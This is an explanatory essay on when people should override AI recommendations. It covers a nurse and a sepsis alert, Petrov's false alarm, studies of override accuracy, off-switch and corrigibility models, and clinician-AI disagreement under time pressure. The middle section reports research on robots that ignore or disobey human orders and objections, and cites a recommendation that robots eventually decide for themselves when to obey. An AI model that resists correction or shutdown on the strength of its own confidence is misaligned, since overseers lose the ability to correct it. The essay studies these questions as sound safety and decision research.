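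Hart and the alert could both have been right. The woman may well have had sepsis, but Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol called for after the alert. The relevant error rate is therefore how often routine fluids are wrong for patients who trigger the alert.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that fluids are wrong for 5 percent of flagged patients, and that 40 percent of those patients have a dialysis catheter, compared with 1 percent of the rest. The catheter then multiplies the odds that fluids are wrong by 40, whereas the unexplained objection multiplied them by six. The chance that fluids are wrong rises from 5 to 68 percent, and refusing them is the better choice even if wrongly withholding fluids is twice as harmful as wrongly giving them. Hart could also name the catheter in a second or two, and anyone in the room could look at it, so the physician could settle the disagreement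 without evaluating the AI system.

Nobody knows how the woman would have fared if she had been given fluids. Hart believed they would have endangered her, and the hospital would not comment on the case. But clinicians probably often know facts that a model lacks. The health policy researcher Ziad Obermeyer told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions.

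Another nurse in the article, who works in intensive care at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team there were false positives. If so, an objection from someone with the rates in the table would be right 86 percent of the time, even without an explanation. Kaiser Permanente said it rigorously tests its AI monitoring tools and monitors them continuously.

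### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker when a satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that Soviet ground radars might give leaders 15 minutes to respond to an attack, and that the military had added the satellites that year to extend this to perhaps 30. Petrov concluded in less than five minutes that the warning was false, according to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001). The likely cause of the false alarm was sunlight reflecting off high clouds into the satellite's infrared sensors.

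According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), Petrov's main reason was that the United States would have attacked with a barrage, not five missiles. Unlike Hart, who had noticed something about one patient, Petrov relied on a general belief about how nuclear wars begin, which he could have stated the day before. His reason was still evidence, because if five missiles are much more likely to appear on the screen because of a fault than because of an attack, seeing only five raises the odds of a fault. But nobody had any record of nuclear attacks to check the belief against.

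Petrov also doubted the alert because he knew the new system had flaws. He said in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that a separate group of operators had registered no missiles, and that the alert seemed suspiciously strong, since it had apparently passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. Ground radar had not confirmed a launch either, he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). The lack of confirmation was weak evidence so early on, because radar detects missiles only well after they take off.

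Petrov put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50, so the decision depended on which mistake would be worse. Dismissing a real attack would have lost the leadership some of the extra warning time from the satellites, but the radars would still have detected the missiles. Confirming a false alarm might have led the leadership to launch a nuclear war. Even odds were therefore more than enough to justify dismissing the alarm. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, has said that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation anyway. If he is right, a wrong confirmation would have been less harmful than the legend suggests, but still dangerous.

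The outcome also can't show how discerning Petrov was. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right that night as well.

### How often overrides turn out to be right

To estimate a person's sensitivity and false alarm rate, researchers need many disagreements and a way to find out who was right.

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had thirteen clinicians diagnose 100 images of eardrums. Three months later the clinicians saw the same images with an AI system's diagnosis but no explanation or confidence score. For the main diagnosis, a clinician's first answer differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. The clinicians adopted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 95.9 percent of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33, or 31.7 percent.

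The study's counts imply that the AI was wrong in only about a tenth of the 499 disagreements, so the clinicians had some sense of when to hold out. But if they had adopted the AI's answer in all 104 cases where they held out, they would have been right in nearly two-thirds of them. Even with the AI's help, every group of clinicians was less accurate than the AI alone, which diagnosed 95 of the 100 images correctly.

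Experience made a large difference. When junior residents rejected the AI's answer, they were right in 8 of 48 cases, compared with 14 of 30 for senior residents and 11 of 26 for professors. The AI can have been right in at most 16 of the 30 cases where senior residents rejected its answer, so a senior resident's objection deserved almost as much weight as the AI's answer. A supervisor should give a junior resident's objection less weight.

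These rates are based on very little data, however. All the AI's errors on the main diagnosis came from five images, and there were only three professors. Yi and colleagues also excluded images on which two specialists disagreed, and those may have been the hardest for both the clinicians and the AI.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides a larger test, using bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where an algorithm recommends whether to release each defendant before trial. By law, judges there must consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

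Two problems make such overrides hard to assess. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody observes what he would have done if released. A judge may also override the algorithm because she is stricter, rather than because she predicts the risk differently. Because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, Angelova and colleagues could estimate how defendants would have behaved if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, and compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

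The judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

Those skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting a person's overrides would not show how skilled they are. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence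 while on release. All the judges had information that the algorithm didn't, but most of them treated ordinary facts as exceptional ones that justified an override.

The study covers one city, with just 62 judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, therefore calls the evidence on what sets the skilled judges apart only suggestive. Angelova and colleagues cite other work with mixed results. Hiring managers who often overrode an algorithm made worse hires. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit their case.

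Neither setting was an emergency. The clinicians typically spent three seconds on an image, but they had a minute and no patient was waiting. Bail hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, but the judges generally made their decisions beforehand from a written report. A nurse in an emergency has less time to think than a judge with a report, but she can see the patient, so her objections could be more or less reliable than these figures suggest.

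### When a machine should yield to an objection

A machine that can ignore an objection needs a way to decide how much weight to give it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that aims to benefit a person but is uncertain of U, the value to her of an action it is considering. U may be negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can let it proceed or switch it off.

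The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E denotes the average over the robot's uncertainty and π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative.

Suppose the robot assigns an 80 percent chance that an action is worth 10 to its user and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If she always knows whether the action would do harm, and blocks it when it would, waiting for her decision is worth 8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and gains whenever it is unsure if the action is good or bad. If such a person switches the robot off, that proves the action was a bad idea.

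Human error weakens this result. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is better than acting at once only if e is less than one third. If the robot is 98 percent sure that the action is good, waiting is better only if the person is wrong less than 4 percent of the time. The odds rule gives the same thresholds. In both cases, the less likely the machine is to be wrong, the more reliable an objection has to be.

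Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

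Here π′(U) measures how sharply the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she reverses what the robot would have chosen. The first term is the gain from her choices being related to what is good for her. The second is the robot's expected loss if she pressed the switch at random. So the robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain and she is more discerning. But designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

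Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed in their examples of human error that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. That seems doubtful for someone with three seconds to stop a car. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic.

The model also assumes that waiting does no harm. In the first example, if the person is wrong 10 percent of the time, the robot gains 2.8 by waiting, so it should act at once if the delay would lose more than that. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the original results depend on this assumption, but keeps it in its own model.

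Garber and colleagues instead drop the assumption that the person knows everything the machine does. In one of their examples, a person who wants to delete some files knows whether her computer runs the old or new version of an operating system, and the AI assistant knows which version its code suits. New code crashes the old system, while old code merely fails on the new one. If the assistant always waits for approval, a rational person on the old system will block all code, including code that would have worked, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to 1.75. If it could tell her which code it has, she could approve exactly the right cases and the average would be 2. One word from either side would be enough, just as Hart needed only to mention the catheter. Limited communication doesn't always help, though.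 In some other cases, allowing a few messages made it optimal for the assistant to defer less often.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers what a person wants from a series of orders. They write that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person always gives the best order. With anyone else, a robot with the right model of the person can do better by sometimes disobeying. Disobeying eventually helps most with the least rational people, but the robot takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are less informative. In an emergency, a machine may be dealing with someone whose orders it has never seen before.

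The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that such a robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that obeys blindly. This resembles a broken-leg case. A machine with no way to represent the catheter would treat Hart's refusal as a mistake, and would give it less weight the more confident it was in its model.

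Milli and colleagues propose a partial remedy. The robot obeys the first several orders and checks whether it would have obeyed a first order based on its own inferences. If it often would have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

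*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further and builds deference into the machine's goals, so that it waits for the person even where maximising expected reward would lead it to act. That protects people against a machine that gives their objections too little weight, but the paper also shows that a machine can accept correction without being beneficial overall. A car built this way would presumably stop if the toddler pressed the switch, so its designers would have to keep the switch out of the toddler's reach.

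## Deferring to the machine, overruling it or asking a second person

Ethicists have proposed three rules for a doctor who disagrees with an AI system: defer to it, overrule it, or ask another doctor. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) test all three on an invented case and find each inadequate.

A 75-year-old arrives in an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a racing heart. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in one of the lung's minor arteries. The hospital has used a system called PE-TER for over five years, and it performs about as well as the doctors. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, drugs that stop clots from growing but make bleeding more likely. Dr Parker, an experienced physician,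 would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

Either could be right. Untreated pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30 percent of patients, but studies suggest that clots this small may not always need treatment, especially in people who bleed easily. Clinical guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. Since the patient is stable, Dr Parker probably has an hour to decide. If the clot were larger and the patient's blood pressure were falling, she might have only a minute.

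### The argument for deferring

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch start from the principle that a doctor should adopt the verdict of a source she knows to be more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable than she is. For example, a general practitioner who is unsure about an MRI scan should adopt a specialist's reading. They assume that AI systems will eventually surpass even the best doctors in some fields and have more of the relevant evidence. They conclude that doctors will then be obliged to follow such systems, other things being equal.

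This argument doesn't apply to Dr Parker, because PE-TER is only about as good as the doctors. Bjerring and Busch also allow for exceptions, such as when a doctor has practical know-how that nobody can encode in a system, or when a treatment conflicts with the patient's values. They mainly want to warn that following opaque systems would undermine a kind of medicine in which doctor and patient share information and decide together.

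Pozzi and colleagues also discuss a milder argument by Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, which doesn't require the machine to be superior. Grote and Berens argue that when a dermatologist and an algorithm reach different diagnoses with similar confidence, deferring to the algorithm seems reasonable because its developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts. That is a better reason for trusting a diagnosis than a treatment recommendation, because a biopsy can show who was right about a skin lesion, but nobody can find out how Dr Parker's patient would have fared on the other treatment.

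The choice of treatment also depends on how the patient weighs the risks and benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for every hundred such patients, a full dose prevents three deaths from clots and causes eight serious bleeds. Even if PE-TER had both figures exactly right, one patient might reasonably accept the drug while another refused it. The patient in this case has had bad experiences with anticoagulants and is worried about bleeding.

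Someone who favours deference can reply that Dr Parker should accept the machine's figures and let the patient decide what to do about them. That seems right when there is time. But PE-TER would have to report the risks, and here it gives only a recommendation. The patient would also have to be well enough to discuss the risks.

Another objection is that a system can be better than a doctor on average but worse for a particular patient. Suppose a system chooses the better treatment for 90 percent of patients and a doctor does so for 80 percent. One patient in twenty has a history of bleeding, and the system is right for only 60 percent of them. It can still average 90 percent if it is right for just under 92 percent of everyone else. If the doctor is right for 80 percent of both groups, she should defer to the system for most patients but not for those with a history of bleeding.

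Every patient is unusual in some way, so a doctor who sets the average aside needs a reason to think that this particular difference matters. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm. Dr Parker has a plausible reason, since anticoagulants are most dangerous for people who bleed. She would have a much better one if the hospital had measured PE-TER's results on such patients.

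### Trusting an expert one cannot check

Philosophers asked when to trust an unexplained verdict long before AI systems produced any. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, explains that Hardwig could imagine collecting some of this evidence himself but has too little time and intellect to collect all of it. Hardwig concludes that relying on someone better informed can be more rational than thinking for oneself. With only a minute to act, Dr Parker would have to rely on others even for things she could normally check.

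Hardwig's experts could give their reasons to someone able to follow them, but an opaque system may have only a track record. Holm (2023) argues that clinicians must also have an explanation of why a system produced its output. Under that requirement, a doctor with only a minute to decide could not use most opaque systems, including ones that are usually right.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought a novice could do better than trust blindly. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he considered a novice facing two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence:

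- the arguments each expert gives
- whether other experts agree
- what qualified assessors think of each expert
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A novice can sometimes check a track record without understanding the field. Anyone can see whether an eclipse occurs when an astronomer predicted it.

*The Deception of Certainty* likens a conflict between a physician and a machine-learning system to Goldman's problem. Dr Parker's position is more awkward than the novice's, because she is one of the two experts and also has to choose between them. Of the items on Goldman's list, she can get arguments about this patient and colleagues' opinions only while the patient waits. But the hospital can find out months earlier who tested PE-TER, who profits from it and how well it has done. If Dr Parker already knows this, she can use it in seconds.

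If the evidence favours the machine, she could weigh its output against her own considerations or let it replace her reasoning. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued for replacement in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), writing mainly about political authority. In his view, a person should accept an authority if she would better act on the reasons that apply to her by following it than by relying on her own judgement. Its directive then replaces those reasons. Linda Zagzebski applied the same idea to beliefs in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes the philosopher Thomas Grundmann as saying that a person who learns what an authority believes should "bracket" her own reasoning on the subject.

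There is an argument for ignoring one's own reasons, even though it sounds perverse. If a doctor who is right 80 percent of the time follows a 90 percent accurate system only when she agrees with it, she will still be right 80 percent of the time. Weighing its output against her own opinion could make her more accurate than either alone, but she would need some idea of how reliable each is when they disagree, as the odds rule requires. Someone who doesn't know that, and has no time to find out, may do better by following the system.

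Replacement has a serious disadvantage when the person has evidence that the machine lacks. If Dr Parker sets aside something the patient told her that PE-TER never had, that information plays no part in the decision. Pozzi and colleagues reject the idea of authority here for a similar reason. They argue that doctors usually need to combine an AI system's output with other evidence, except when the output can stand alone, as with some systems that detect diabetic eye disease from images.

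### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Raz's theory leaves room for another exception, for directives that are clearly mistaken. He distinguished clear mistakes from great ones with the example of adding about thirty numbers. If exactly one of them has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, although it may be off by less than one. Another total could be off by thousands, and nobody would know without redoing the sum. Spotting a clear mistake doesn't require going through the reasoning behind a directive, so a person can refuse to follow clearly mistaken directives and still let an authority replace her reasoning the rest of the time.

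In Pozzi and colleagues' account, PE-TER compares the patient with others who were stable and generally healthy, a poor match for someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If the screen showed "no previous bleeding", Dr Parker could see the error at once. She would then lose her reason to defer, but she wouldn't yet know that monitoring was better, because a full dose might still be right.

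Now suppose the screen shows that PE-TER took the bleeding into account and still recommended a full dose. It may have given the bleeding far too little weight, which could kill the patient. That would be a great mistake but not a clear one, since Dr Parker could find it only by weighing the risks herself. She might feel that nobody should give a full dose to someone who has bled before, but that isn't obvious under the guidelines.

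The harm at stake matters in deciding whether to override a machine, but it isn't evidence that the machine has made a mistake. In an emergency it is easy to confuse the two. The reactor operator, for example, may be so afraid of cracking the lining that she concludes that the alarm is false.

A feeling of certainty is a poor guide too, as Kahneman and Klein agreed. A more useful test is whether the person can point to the error and have a colleague confirm it within seconds. The dialysis catheter that the nurse Adam Hart noticed would pass that test, but a sense that the patient "doesn't look like a clot" would not. The test will miss many serious errors, because a person with only a minute will probably not discover that a machine has weighed correct inputs badly when its output is plausible.

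### Giving the human the final say

The main argument for letting a doctor overrule the machine is that someone has to answer for the treatment, and a machine can't. It would be unfair to hold the doctor responsible for a decision she had no power to change, so she should have the final say. Another argument is that a doctor can catch the machine's errors, because she sees and hears things that its data leave out.

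Many clinicians and patients accept some version of this view. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from 2020 and 2021 with 11 Dutch cardiologists and 20 patients. Ten of the cardiologists thought clinicians should remain fully responsible when they use the system. One added that if strict rules tied treatment to the system's score, the cardiologist would no longer be responsible. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5 percent of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, while 8.4 percent agreed that the algorithm's should.

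These answers show what people find acceptable, but not who is more often right. Drogt and colleagues warn against dismissing AI too quickly, because some of the cardiologists said they would trust the system if it confirmed their intuition. A doctor who follows a system only when it agrees with her makes the same decisions she would have made without it, but with more confidence.

The responsibility argument is also limited. It supports giving Dr Parker the power to reject PE-TER's recommendation, but doesn't help her decide whether to use it. Pozzi and colleagues quote one set of guidelines that calls for people to overrule AI predictions "when necessary", without specifying when that is. Their discussion also includes a warning about careless overrides. In the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, five people suffered serious injuries after staff overrode a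 computerised safety system. Pozzi and colleagues found little research on patients harmed because a doctor wrongly overruled an AI system, so nobody knows how common that is.

Defenders can point out that no guideline could list every situation in which a doctor should overrule a machine, and that professional judgement is there to cover the rest. But guidance could be much more specific than "when necessary". For example, it could tell doctors to reject an output that rests on a false input, or to ask for the system's error rate on similar patients.

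Overruling can also waste useful information. After seeing PE-TER's recommendation, Dr Parker might choose a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. She would keep the final say and still learn something from the machine. This is consistent with the responsibility argument, so the objection applies only to someone who thinks that having the final say means sticking to her first opinion.

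### Asking a second physician

Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement" in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, under which a physician may go ahead if the AI system's diagnosis matches hers but must ask another physician if it differs.

They begin with disagreements between two doctors, who are roughly equal as experts. The doctor in charge can't dismiss her colleague's diagnosis without justification, but the two can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they see that they need more evidence. An AI system doesn't give reasons of the required kind or respond to them, and it can't share responsibility. A doctor who disagrees with it therefore has a contrary opinion that she can't dismiss or discuss. If she consults a second doctor, they can discuss the diagnosis and share the responsibility.

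Kempt and Nagel compare the machine to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with a doctor's diagnosis, gives a different one, and dies before they can discuss it. They think the doctor shouldn't simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. The example is only partly convincing, because the colleague's death doesn't make the diagnosis any less likely to be right. A doctor with one minute to act would be foolish to ignore it. She could adopt it and take responsibility for doing so.

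Suppose there are two possible treatments, a system picks the better one for 90 percent of patients, each doctor does so for 80 percent, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, the first doctor and the system disagree in 26, and the system is right in 18 of those. If a second doctor settles the 26 disputes, she will be right in about 21. The rule therefore gets about 93 cases right, compared with 90 for always deferring to the system and 80 for always overruling it.

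That advantage depends on the second doctor being right in more than 69 percent of the disputed cases. She may not be if she had the same training as the first doctor and the same symptom misleads them both. Goldman similarly argued that another expert's agreement adds little unless her opinion is at least partly independent.

The rule also doesn't catch the two cases in 100 where the first doctor and the system agree on the wrong treatment. In *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, Jongsma and Sand argue that agreement should carry the same burden of proof as disagreement. Still, a hospital can't ask for a second opinion on every patient, and it is sensible to start with disagreements, since they include most of the first doctor's errors.

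Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion may come too late, because treatment for a pulmonary embolism has to be prompt. The objection is strong for a patient whose condition is deteriorating, but less persuasive in their own case, where the patient is stable and Dr Parker was planning to wait anyway. In the 26 disputed cases above, asking a second doctor raises the chance of choosing correctly from 69 to 80 percent. If waiting reduces the benefit of the right treatment by more than about 13 percent, following the system at once is better. When the benefit falls by 10 percent a minute, the first doctor has less than a minute and a half to find a second, explain the case and hear the answer.

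Asking a second doctor helps more when the system is no better than the doctors, as with PE-TER. If the system and both doctors are each right 80 percent of the time, then when the first doctor and the system disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The second doctor's opinion raises the chance of choosing correctly from 50 to 80 percent, which would justify a wait of about four minutes at the same rate of decay.

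Pozzi and colleagues add that a second physician might recommend yet another treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots. Dr Parker would then have three recommendations and even less time.

Kempt and Nagel assume that experts are present. They accept that the need to provide care outweighs their worries about responsibility when there are no doctors and laypeople have a usable diagnostic system. The same reasoning seems to cover a doctor who is alone at night with a minute to act. Their rule also assumes that the doctor makes her diagnosis before seeing the machine's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they worry that a doctor who saw the machine's answer first could fit her own to it. In an emergency, the machine's output often comes first because an alert brings the doctor to the patient.

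### From an hour to a minute

The table shows what Dr Parker could do under each rule as her time budget shrinks.

| Rule | One hour | Ten minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | Check PE-TER's inputs, look up its record on similar patients and talk to the patient | Check the main inputs and ask the patient one or two questions | Look for a clear mistake and otherwise rely on what she already knows of its record |
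| Overrule | Reconsider her own view and possibly revise it | Identify her main reason and check it | Act on her first impression |
| Ask a second physician | Discuss the scan and the history with a specialist | Telephone a colleague with a summary | Ask whoever is in the room |

When a doctor has no time to evaluate the machine's reasoning, deferring to it has fewer safeguards but is probably almost as accurate, because the machine produces the same output whether she has an hour or a minute. Overruling it becomes less accurate, because she is relying on her first impression. The responsibility argument also weakens, because it is harder to answer for a decision one had no time to understand. The Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles that Pozzi and colleagues cite, requires a human to make the final decision on matters affecting a person's life, but only "where time and circumstance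 permit".

A shorter deadline generally favours deferring to a machine with a good record on similar cases, but only if someone has already checked that record, because a doctor can't check it in a minute. She may also know something about the patient, such as a history of bleeding, that she can recall immediately and that outweighs the machine's record.

### Leaving the disagreement unresolved

Pozzi and colleagues think all three rules wrongly assume that settling a disagreement always means deciding whether the human or the machine has more authority. The right response depends on the source of the disagreement. Dr Parker and PE-TER may be using different evidence, because she has seen and spoken to the patient. They may have the same evidence and weigh it differently. Or the conflict may be about values, such as how much risk of bleeding to accept to avoid a dangerous clot. Both recommendations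 can be cautious, one about clots and the other about bleeding.

Heslin (2026), in *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, similarly writes that a disagreement need not mean either side has made an error. Besides overruling the machine or deferring to it, a doctor who accepts this can repeat a test, adjust a dose, postpone treatment or refer the patient to a specialist. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for all disagreements would be undesirable, because the disagreements have too many different causes and both sides may be wrong.

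This is a good description of what Dr Parker should do if she has an hour, but most of these responses take time, and Heslin notes that emergency departments allow little time for reflection or for consulting others. A compromise is also not always available or safe. A short course of anticoagulants may be a sensible one, but half-flooding a reactor is not. If Dr Parker has no protocol and no time, she will still act, perhaps out of habit or because a senior colleague is watching.

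A person can act, however, without settling whether the machine is right. Dr Parker could start the anticoagulant while still doubting PE-TER, tell the patient about the disagreement, and review the case half an hour later. This works best when she can stop the treatment before it does much harm. It helps little with a clot-dissolving drug, which may cause a fatal bleed before anyone has reconsidered.

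The distinction between kinds of disagreement can also help her decide quickly, although Pozzi and colleagues don't develop it for this purpose. If she has a fact that PE-TER lacks, she should state it and act on it if it is decisive. If the conflict is about values and the patient has already said what matters most to them, the patient's answer should normally settle it. If she and the machine have the same facts but weigh them differently, a minute is too short to find out which weighing is better, so she has to rely on what she already knows about how often each of them is right, or on a rule the hospital chose beforehand.

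## How time pressure changes reliance on machine advice in emergency medicine

A doctor with one minute to act can follow or reject a machine's advice but can't evaluate it. Following it is usually quicker, and in experiments people often rely on machines more as deadlines shorten, at least when they see the advice before forming their own view. In a large trial on real emergency calls, however, people mostly acted as they would have without the machine.

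### Whichever answer comes first

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien came with symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a prescription, so the task needed logic but no medical knowledge. An AI system recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one otherwise. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle, while others had to answer first and could revise after seeing it. Some had two on-screen timers, one for the whole session and one suggesting a minute per alien, and the rest had none.

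The table gives the results for 316 people. The best medicine scored 1 and the second-best scored 0.5.

| Help given | Score, without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Agreement with poor advice, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

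Time limits made people much more likely to agree with wrong or second-best advice if they saw it before answering. The increase was smaller, and may have been due to chance, if they had to answer first. Yet time pressure lowered accuracy by only about three points among people with advice, compared with fifteen among people without it. People under pressure followed more bad advice, but they also followed good advice on puzzles they would otherwise have got wrong.

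Under pressure, answering first took 14 seconds longer and raised the score by two points, a difference that chance could explain. If the gain is real and the benefit of a correct act fades with time, as in the earlier worked example, the gain justifies the delay only when the benefit fades by less than about 11 percent a minute.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off for the same participants and found no clear rise in agreement with poor advice when the timers were on. Participants who had worked against a timer kept working fast after it was gone. If doctors do the same, those used to deciding in a minute may still rush when they have ten.

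Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, also studied advice that comes first. Their participants predicted students' performance with an AI system's prediction already in view, and having more time made them more likely to depart from a wrong one. The researchers describe this kind of anchoring with a version of the odds rule:

odds of "yes" = (evidence ratio)^α × (machine ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ.

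The evidence ratio measures how strongly the person's own evidence favours "yes", and the machine ratio measures how strongly the machine's output favours it. All three exponents equal 1 for someone who weighs everything correctly. If the person anchors on the machine, β is greater than 1.

Suppose a doctor starts with even odds on whether a patient needs blood. Her examination favours "no" by 4 to 1, and the machine's recommendation favours "yes" by 3 to 1. If she weighs both correctly, the odds of "yes" are 3 to 4, so she should withhold the blood. If she instead gives the recommendation too much weight, raising its 3 to the power β = 1.5, the odds of "yes" become 5.2 to 4 and she gives the blood.

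A hurried doctor can reach the same answer without bias. If she has had time for only part of the examination, and what she has found favours "no" by just 2 to 1, the odds of "yes" are 3 to 2, so following the machine is the right response to what she knows. Greater reliance on a machine under time pressure therefore doesn't prove automation bias by itself. Automation bias requires that other evidence was available, and evidence on the screen can be unavailable to a doctor who has no time to read it.

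As a remedy, Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time on cases where the AI system had low confidence and less time on the rest. This helped people reject low-confidence predictions that were wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same as under other ways of dividing the time, presumably because people lost some of the gain on the cases they had to rush.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023) studied people who answered before they saw the AI's advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues, having less time to revise an answer usually made these people rely on the AI less, while having less time to study the problem had no consistent effect.

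Time pressure seems to make people keep whichever answer they had first, whether it was the machine's or their own. A doctor who makes her own diagnosis before looking at the screen is therefore less likely to be misled by wrong advice, but also less likely to benefit from correct advice. In an emergency, though, the machine's alert often arrives before the doctor has made a diagnosis.

### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

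Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous, because some genetic tests are unreliable if the share is too low. They normally do this quickly and by eye. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate this share for 20 images, then repeat the estimates at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI estimates came from a real system, which did well on about half the images and made serious errors on many of the others.

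An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, or about 7 percent, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. These cases were split evenly between estimates made with and without the countdown, but the countdown seemed to make the errors larger. The final estimates were on average 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 without it.

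With only nineteen cases on each side, neither comparison is reliable. The 7 percent is also hard to interpret. It is a share of all the estimates, including the many for which the AI was right, so wrong advice must have misled people more often than that. But nobody made the estimates twice without the AI, and experts vary a good deal on this task, so some might have crossed the 25 percent line on a second look anyway.

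The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when experts moved their estimates across the 25 percent line to agree with the AI, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right only 29 times. Advice can make estimates more accurate on average and still lead to more wrong decisions, which may affect the patient's treatment.

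To measure how far the experts moved towards the advice, Rosbach and colleagues used the formula

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|).

An expert who first estimates 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant increase.

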